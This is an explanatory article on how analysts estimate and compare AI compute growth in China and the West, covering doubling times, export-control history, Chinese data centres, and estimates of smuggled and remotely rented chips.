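# Comparing the growth of AI compute and compute efficiency in China and the West: doubling times, trend lines and crossover dates

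## What is compared, and how growth is expressed

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Analysts who compare China and the West in AI often begin by estimating how fast each side's compute is growing, and how fast each side's developers are learning to get the same results with less of it. Some then extend the two trends to see whether China would catch up, and when. Depending on the study, "the West" can mean the United States, American companies, or every country except China.

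China is well behind in compute on every recent estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China at 15%. *AI chips*, a collection of estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's lower share in the second estimate is not evidence that it lost ground, because the first covers supercomputers and the second covers chips.

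### Compute and compute efficiency

Analysts focus on compute partly because models have improved as developers have used more of it in training. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capability. The two-thirds figure is an average over ten years and many developers. Compute is also easier to track than training methods. Chips leave traces in company accounts, customs records and satellite images of data centres, whereas a better training method may leave none outside the laboratory that found it.

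Compute efficiency covers much of that remaining third. It describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it improves through better algorithms, data and training methods. If a developer needs 100 units of compute to reach some test score this year and 50 units to reach the same score next year, its compute efficiency has doubled, even if it has bought no new chips. Engineers also use "efficiency" for the electricity a chip consumes per calculation, or for the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Those measures depend on the hardware and how well people use it, whereas compute efficiency here means how much a model learns from a given number of calculations.

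### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format that computers use for fractions. Multiplying two lists of 1,000 numbers item by item and adding up the results takes 1,999 FLOP (1,000 multiplications and 999 additions). Analysts measure the total work in a training run in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3×10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5×10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra at the end of 2023.

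FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. It relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relates to kilometres. Writers often confuse the two units, so it is worth checking which one a source means. Nvidia's H100 chip has a theoretical peak speed of about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI. Ten thousand H100s running at that speed would together perform 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s and complete GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ FLOP in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. A real run would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At a third of peak speed, it would take about five weeks.

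Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts usually convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the quantity of chips that has the same rated peak speed as one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100, so a million of them are about 2.3 million H100e. The same method works for China's leading domestic chips. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) assume that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 1.5 to 1.6×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, a little over three-quarters of the H100's figure. Their estimate of some 600,000 units for 2025 is therefore equivalent to about 460,000 H100e. Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure for the 910C, so the researchers doubled the 16-bit figure.

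The H100e is a convenient but rough unit because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering users. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year on an index that includes memory and communication, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit compute alone. The H100e also understates what Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, can do, because Nvidia cut the chip's processing power but kept its fast memory. For training, peak operations per second is still the most useful single measure, and most growth estimates for China and the West are based on it.

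Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by compute efficiency relative to a base year. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains one model with 1×10²⁵ FLOP in the base year and another with 4×10²⁵ FLOP two years later, when its efficiency has tripled. The later run has an effective compute of 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the developer would have needed to train the same model with base-year methods. A rival that used half as much physical compute, 2×10²⁵ FLOP, but had become six times as efficient would have the same effective compute. Comparing chips alone can therefore mislead, and an error in the efficiency estimate distorts the result as much as the same percentage error in the chip count.

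### Growth factors and doubling times

Compute has grown by multiplication rather than by addition, so analysts describe it with a growth factor, g, the number by which the quantity is multiplied each year. Then

quantity(t) = quantity(0) × g^t

with t in years. Epoch AI tried this on the training runs above. Starting from GPT-3's 3×10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and growing at 4x per year for about three and a half years gives 3×10²³ × 4^3.5, or roughly 4×10²⁵ FLOP, for December 2023. At 5x per year the answer is about 8×10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google released that month, was 5×10²⁵, between the two.

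The formula can also be solved for g, which is the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, raised to the power 1/t. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. That is nearly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 used a little over five years earlier, or growth of 4.3x per year. Two points are too few for a reliable trend, so analysts normally fit a line through many models. Epoch AI's fit for frontier language models since 2020 is about 5x per year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

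The doubling time follows from the same formula. Setting g^t equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / ln g in years, so

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

At 2.5x per year, ln g is 0.916, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916 = 9.1 months. The table lists this rate and three others that are common in comparisons of China and the West.

| Growth factor | ln g | Doubling time | Multiple after three years |
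|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x per year | 0.916 | 9.1 months | 16 |
| 2.9x per year | 1.065 | 7.8 months | 24 |
| 3.3x per year | 1.194 | 7.0 months | 36 |
| 4.8x per year | 1.569 | 5.3 months | 111 |

The last column shows how quickly small differences in doubling time build up. After three years, a quantity that doubles every 7.0 months has grown more than twice as much as one that doubles every 9.1 months.

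Two of these rates describe nearly the same thing. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson fitted a trend to the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide in each quarter since 2022 and got 3.3x per year. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported 2.5x per year for quarterly additions since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when the first wave of H100 buying followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Only the earlier rate includes that surge. Both rates describe growth in the capacity added each quarter, so a doubling time of nine months means that sales, rather than the total stock of chips, double in nine months.

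People often make mistakes when converting growth rates. Growth of 2.5x per year is an increase of 150%, not 250%. It is about 26% per quarter, since 1.26⁴ is about 2.5. A single quarter's growth is also an unreliable guide to annual growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would be 16x per year if it continued, but that is unlikely.

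Charts of compute nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up is a multiplication. Taking logarithms of the growth formula shows why:

log quantity(t) = log quantity(0) + t × log g

This is the equation of a straight line with slope log g. A quantity that grows 2.5x per year goes from 1 to 2.5, 6.3, 15.6 and 39 in four years. On a linear axis, its curve looks flat at first and then rises steeply, but on a base-10 logarithmic axis it rises by about 0.4 every year. A steeper line means faster growth, a bend means that the growth factor has changed, and the vertical distance between two lines shows the ratio between the two quantities. The American lead of about seven to one in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate would have the same height on such a chart whether the totals were in thousands or millions of chips. If the trailing side's line is steeper and both lines stay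 straight, they will eventually meet.

### What China could buy, and when

Chinese growth rates have an extra complication because the supply of foreign chips has depended on decisions by both the US and Chinese governments. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, sets the American rules. China has set its own limits, mainly to favour domestic chips. These are the main dates.

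- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).
- October 2023: BIS extended the controls to chips just below the 2022 thresholds, including the A800 and H800. Nvidia brought out the weaker H20 for China, which remained legal to sell.
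- April 2025: The Trump administration halted H20 exports. It told Nvidia in July that they could resume, as Becher (2026), in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, recounts, and in August BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- July to September 2025: Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20, and Beijing reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). In September the regulators in effect blacklisted another Nvidia chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.
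- January 2026: Following an announcement by President Trump in December, BIS began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explains. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use. Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances such as university research, according to a report in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).
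- About May 2026: No H200 had yet shipped. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China and Beijing wanted Nvidia hardware kept to overseas operations, a stalemate that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes.
- August 2026: Beijing let in the first H200s under case-by-case import licences. Most of each buyer's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported.
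- November 2026: Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping the H200 or other licensed chips of that generation to China, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported.
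- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule on remote access took effect, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out. Until then Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, apparently lawfully, although BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade this. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, a conversion that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

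### From a quantity to a crossover date

To estimate a crossover date, when the two trend lines meet, an analyst must first choose which quantity to compare. One model's training compute, a country's installed stock of chips and its new chip purchases each quarter can grow at different rates. The analyst must also decide whether a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as Chinese. The next steps are to collect the data, which is patchy for China, and fit a growth factor to it. Efficiency needs a separate growth estimate for each side. The analyst can then calculate a crossover date, with a range of dates around it. This calculation assumes that the trends continue, so the analyst must check whether chip factories, memory suppliers, power grids and budgets can sustain them. Finally, the analyst must consider capability separately, because a country could draw level in compute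 and still have weaker models, or have equally good models well before its compute catches up.

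## Choosing the quantity and deciding what counts as Chinese

Comparisons of China and the West use at least five quantities: the speed of the best chip, the capacity of the largest data centre, the installed stock of compute, additions to that stock, and the training compute of the leading models. A doubling time means little unless the quantity is specified.

Chip speed measures the quality of the hardware available to developers. It jumps when a designer such as Nvidia or Huawei releases a new generation, and it doesn't account for how many chips factories can make. A country can therefore catch up in chip speed while falling further behind in the amount of compute it produces. Epoch AI has judged that Chinese hardware is closing the gap in stated specifications. Yet its research collection, *Geopolitics of AI*, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power,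 and says that share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

The largest data centre sets a rough limit on the size of the training run a developer can carry out at one site. Its capacity can grow faster than a country's total because companies can put a larger share of their chips there. Better chips also increase its capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the world record for the power that one site's computers can draw has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or 2.3x per year. The record for computing capacity doubled every 7 months, or 3.3x per year. The ratio of these rates implies that compute per watt at the record sites grew about 1.4x per year.

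Installed stock is the compute a country has for all its AI work, including research, training and answering users. New additions show how fast that stock is building up, and they respond sooner when an export rule changes or a new factory opens. The two can grow at very different rates. If a hypothetical country starts with 100 units of compute and adds 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, its additions double every year, but its stock goes from 110 to 130 to 170, growing by 18% and then 31%. If a rival starts with 1,000 units and adds 30 a year, the smaller country passes it in new additions in the third year, when it still has less than a sixth of the rival's stock. China could therefore overtake the United States in additions while the United States kept a large lead in installed stock for years afterwards. Figures for additions usually come from sales, as in Epoch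 AI's count of chips that designers have sold or shipped, and data centres switch those chips on some time later.

The training compute of the leading models is closest to what most people want to know, which is how much computation goes into the best model on each side. In Epoch AI's fit, the training compute of frontier language models grows about 5x per year, roughly twice the recent growth factor of the world's chip stock. Developers can raise training compute faster than the stock grows by running the chips for longer or giving the biggest run a larger share of them, although no run can use more chips than exist. Likewise, a country with few chips can still train a very large model if it concentrates them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, doubts in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that China will concentrate its chips enough, because its AI companies compete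 vigorously with one another for them.

### Horinger and the world record

Data centres make a good test case because satellites can photograph them. In August 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world was a Google site with about 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, passed it within weeks, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites later held the record in turn. By May 2026 the record was about 760,000 H100e, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was due to reach 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI fitted a trend to this series, with a doubling time of 7 months.

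Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia seems to have kept pace. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 19,000 H100e in June 2025, when the first building was running, and at 81,000 in August 2026. That is a 4.3-fold increase in a little over 14 months, or a doubling time of 6.8 months.

However, Horinger grows one building at a time. Its capacity stayed at 19,000 H100e for eleven months, rose to 41,000 in May 2026 when satellite images showed a second building operating, and almost doubled again on 18 August with a third. The doubling time depends heavily on which of these steps the analyst includes.

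| Period | H100e at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 to 17 August 2026 | 19,000 to 41,000 | 12.8 months |
| 11 June 2025 to 18 August 2026 | 19,000 to 81,000 | 6.8 months |
| 18 August 2026 to February 2028 (projected) | 81,000 to 141,000 | 22.5 months |
| 11 June 2025 to February 2028 (projected) | 19,000 to 141,000 | 11.1 months |

Moving the end date by one day nearly halves the doubling time. With only three buildings in operation, the series is too short to support a growth rate, and the similarity between its 6.8-month doubling time and the global figure of 7 months is largely a coincidence.

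Even if the 6.8-month doubling time were reliable, Horinger would not be catching up, because two quantities that double at the same speed keep the same ratio. Horinger had about 6% of the record site's capacity in late June 2025 and has about 7% of Colossus 2's now. Over that period it added 62,000 H100e, while the record rose by about 800,000. Its current capacity roughly matches that of the world's largest site in August 2024, so it is two years behind on this measure. If Horinger reaches its projected 141,000 H100e in early 2028 and Meta's planned Hyperion site reaches its projected 3.7 million, Horinger will have about 4% of Hyperion's capacity.

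This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the world record can move to a new site whenever an old one fills up, while Horinger is a single campus. Huawei is building another campus at Wuhu. It should have about 151,000 H100e by December 2027, according to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka about Epoch AI's study. Taking the larger Huawei campus at each date shortens the projected doubling time from 22.5 months to about 18, which is still far longer than the world record's.

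Chinese sites are also harder to find and measure. Epoch AI's data-centre database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. For Horinger, the researchers used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. The cooling equipment implied 286 megawatts (MW) for four buildings, compared with 304 MW for the campus's electrical substation and 230 MW for its backup generators. Errors in identifying the chips can be larger than errors in measuring the power. Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site was 130,000 H100e in June 2026 but only 32,000 by July (Epoch AI, *Alibaba Zhangbei*). The June figure would have been a Chinese record, well above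 anything Horinger had reached.

### A gigawatt in Z.ai's name

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, had built a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. Its power capacity would be nearly six times that of Horinger. The claim came from one person familiar with the matter, and the site was only partly in operation, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*. Z.ai had installed at least 10,000 chips there, but according to Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2*, nobody outside the company knew what share of the planned total this was.

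Horinger has about 113,000 Ascend chips on 170 MW. At the same density, Z.ai's full gigawatt would hold about 665,000 chips, equivalent to about 480,000 H100e. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in the whole of 2026. Z.ai could also buy from other Chinese designers, and some of the gigawatt may go to cooling, which would reduce the number of chips needed. Even so, Z.ai could hardly have filled the site by July. The 10,000 known chips are 1.5% of the number a full site would hold, and if they are 910Cs, they amount to fewer than 8,000 H100e. A careful dataset would list the site at 8,000 H100e or more and put the gigawatt in a separate column for planned power.

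DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has a gigawatt-scale project in Inner Mongolia that should be treated the same way. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies that each 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, so this first batch would be about 78,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger has today. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference (running finished models to answer users), so they would not add to its training compute.

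### Whose compute is it?

The largest data centre that serves Chinese companies may be outside China. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to have 490,000 by October. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes its tenants as probably Chinese and names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as DayOne's likely main customer. Counting compute by location excludes Nusajaya and puts China's largest site at about 7% of Colossus 2, whereas counting by user could raise the figure to about 45%, assuming that Chinese companies rent all of Nusajaya.

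Analysts use four rules to assign compute to a country. For the training compute of individual models, the natural rule is to go by where the developer has its headquarters, so a model that Alibaba trains counts as Chinese wherever the chips are. The BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access similarly covers any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese. The headquarters rule is easy to apply to a published model but less useful for a stock of chips, since a cloud company may rent the same chips to an American customer one month and a Chinese one the next.

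Ownership is easier to trace than use because chip purchases show up in company accounts and sales estimates, but the two can differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use, so a ranking by ownership would place these two leading developers near the bottom.

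Location is the right choice for questions about electricity supply or which government could inspect the chips or shut them down. It has the same weakness as ownership, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that people in other countries can use many of the systems in its database.

The remaining rule assigns compute to whoever can use it, including over the internet. This comes closest to measuring what a country's developers can do, but it is hard to apply because rental contracts are mostly private. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a dataset built to apply this rule to the leading developers. Counting remote access makes a substantial difference for China, since ChinaTalk estimates that it supplied about a fifth of the country's compute in November 2026.

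Counting remote compute as Chinese changes the growth rate as well as the total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese users had access to 4.6 million H100e in 2026, about 1 million of it remote, and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, with 2.8 million remote. These figures appear in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. With remote compute, the total grows 1.9x in a year and doubles in about 13 months. Without it, the total grows 1.7x and doubles in about 16 months. The institute made this forecast before the BIS rule, which targets remote compute.

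Epoch AI has published one share for China based on who owns the chips and another based on where they end up. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought, but not smuggled chips or compute rented abroad. The share had fallen over time, so Chinese companies' holdings were growing more slowly than the world total. The customs-based estimate of about 10% reflects where chips have ended up since 2022, and also excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

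Smuggling could explain much of the difference. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. China's 5% share would then be about 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, and adding them would raise China's share to about 8%. The two shares also cover different periods and come from different records, so they would not match exactly even without smuggling.

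The crossover date depends heavily on which share the analyst starts from. By destination, the United States leads China by about seven to one. By ownership, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together lead all of China by about fourteen to one. Closing the wider gap would take China one more doubling relative to the United States than closing the narrower one. An analyst also has to apply the same rule to both sides. Counting Malaysian data centres as Chinese because of their tenants, while crediting the United States only with chips on American soil, would make the gap look smaller than it is under either rule.

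### When peak speed misleads

All of these shares and totals are based on peak speed, which can be a very misleading measure of a chip. The H20, for example, has reduced processing power but fast memory. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, which Epoch AI thinks is full of H20s, uses about as much power as Horinger, which has Huawei chips (169 MW and 170 MW), and each site cost about $6.4 billion. Measured in H100e, Horinger is two and a half times as large. Yet ChinaTalk rates Huawei's 910C as slightly worse than the H20 for training, which partly reverses their order by peak speed. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which makes it harder for developers to reach the chips' peak speeds.

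Measuring compute by rated speed can distort a growth rate. By that measure, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI compute in China, after official H20 exports paused. When a Chinese company buys 910Cs instead of H20s, its total in H100e rises sharply even if its training runs go no faster. Part of China's measured growth since then may come from this change of supplier.

For inference, Epoch AI has built an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent. In the standard task, as described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the work, the model already holds about 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones for each request. A chip's score therefore depends on its peak speed and also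 on the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips and its ability to calculate with less precise numbers.

By this index, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x), counting all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. The peak 8-bit compute of the same chips grew 2.6x over that year, so agent capacity doubled every 5.4 months and peak compute every 8.7 months. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which by mid-2026 supplied about half of the world's peak compute but 73% of its agent capacity. Blackwell chips therefore had about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of peak compute as other chips.

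The index ignores how mature a chip's software is, and in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, one of the leading Blackwell systems achieved only about half the throughput the index predicted. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6x growth of the whole stock, and Nvidia's next generation offers a smaller improvement than Blackwell did.

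Measuring China's compute by this index instead of peak speed would probably make its H20s count for more, because of their memory. But Chinese developers can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, so they largely lack the hardware behind the worldwide jump. Their share of the world's capacity for running agents may well have fallen over that year, even if their share of peak compute did not.

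## Building a record of Chinese compute from incomplete evidence

No public register lists the AI chips that Chinese developers use, and the owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to disclose them. Analysts estimate the total either by adding up the chips that reached Chinese users or by working back from the AI services that Chinese companies run. The Chinese government also publishes a national figure. The results look similar for the end of 2025 but are much less useful for estimating how fast the total is growing.

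### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply-side count by Aqib Zakaria, estimates the total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The count covers chips that Chinese buyers had acquired by about the end of 2025, plus chips they could rent abroad.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
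| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that leading designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, it is about 9%. The 5% ownership share and the 10% import share also exclude rented chips.

Legal imports are the most certain part of the record. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, and their accounts show roughly what they sell to China. An analyst can also count almost every A800, H800 and H20 as Chinese, since Nvidia designed them for that market. ChinaTalk took its quantities from Epoch AI: about 1.5 million H20s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 198,000 A100s, plus some AMD chips. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, and China's share of the sales is partly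 a guess. H20s make up three-quarters of the imported chips but less than half of the imported compute in H100e, since each counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

Huawei made 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips, as about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine smaller designers made the rest. The largest of these, Alibaba's T-Head, had sold some 470,000 chips, but they are so much slower that they add up to only 70,500 H100e. Company reports give a reasonable idea of the number of chips. The conversion to H100e is less certain, because it relies on rated speeds that outsiders have had little chance to test. The counts also don't all end on the same date. For at least three of the small designers, they stop around June 2025. This hardly affects the total, but growth calculations would have to correct for it.

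Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the count. ChinaTalk began with clusters built abroad for Chinese companies, above all a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, and gave each a range of possible sizes. It used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The central estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times.

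Known deals account for only a small part of ChinaTalk's estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion contract that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 37,500 H100e, and 27 such contracts would be needed to match the estimate. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms. A separate analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, and the true figure is probably near the low end if press reports are accurate.

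Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk also doubts this because of the delay on long-distance connections. The delay between Beijing and Johor matters little if the whole run takes place inside one cluster in Johor, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

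Rented chips make up 36% of this total, but about a fifth in the newsletter's later estimate for November 2026. The share could have fallen just because the stock inside China grew.

### Estimating the smuggled part

For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk treated them all as H100s or H200s, which count as one H100e each. For 2025, it ran its own simulation, which gave a central estimate of 312,000 H100e. It had raised this estimate by 30%, from 240,000, after news that US prosecutors had accused people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting some $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

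Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher central estimate, 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and is sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the trade separately from diversions and from resales.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed allegations from 2024 and 2025 involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total, with Supermicro accounting for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for another 111,000. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling,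 assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling. It based that proportion partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting central estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The number of dealers is fairly well known, since in 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 and the New York Times nearly 100, but sales per dealer are much less certain. Epoch AI usually assumes that each dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper end for the months in 2025 when the US had halted H20 sales, because the Financial Times reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of hardware in that period. Adding about a fifth for buyers who don't use dealers gives a central estimate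 of 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined figure of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely on some of the same press investigations.

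Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's 378,000, but the gap is 47% when measured in H100e. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells such as the B200, while ChinaTalk's estimate includes more H100s. Reporting from the grey market and the Supermicro indictment both describe large numbers of Blackwells, which favours Epoch AI's mix.

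Assumptions about which chips were smuggled also affect the estimated growth rate. Smuggling grew 2.2x from 2024 to 2025 by ChinaTalk's figures and 3.0x by Epoch AI's. Epoch AI reads the CNAS estimate for 2024 as 103,000 H100e rather than 140,000, because CNAS assumed about a third of the chips were older A100s. If ChinaTalk's figures started from 103,000, they would also show 3.0x growth.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consists of servers with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it represents about 180,000 H100e. Malaysia is only one route, so this supports a total in the hundreds of thousands, but it doesn't show whether 450,000 or 660,000 is more accurate.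 Using Epoch AI's figure instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the national total from 2.8 million to about 3.1 million.

### How firm is 2.8 million?

The lower ends of ChinaTalk's four ranges add up to 1.75 million and the upper ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly the range it gives for the total. Adding them this way assumes that if one part is too low, the others are too. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and the 90% range would be more like 2.2 to 4 million. The right range is probably somewhere in between, because the categories overlap. A Megaspeed server that stayed in Malaysia may belong with rented compute, while one that went on to China belongs with smuggled chips, and an analyst could easily count it in both categories or neither.

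ChinaTalk had a second analyst, Nick Corvino, estimate the same total from the demand side, and the two did not compare results until both had finished. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Corvino also got 2.8 million H100e. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Running China's AI services takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously. The largest item is business customers, at about 50,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses come to about 45,000, which is the figure Corvino trusts least.
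2. Chips that answer users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino built this up from the figure DeepSeek published for its V3 model, raised by half in case DeepSeek had understated it, and then allowed for the runs and experiments of some twenty organisations. If a training chip is available for about 2,300 useful hours a year, the work needs 128,000 H100e.
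4. Together these make about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of China's whole fleet is in operation at any moment, and 558,000 divided by 0.2 is 2.8 million.

The last step largely determines the answer. Corvino considers shares from 10% to 30% plausible, which give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Any share between about 12% and 31% puts the total inside the supply-side range, so some agreement was likely whatever the true figure, and the near-exact match is mostly luck.

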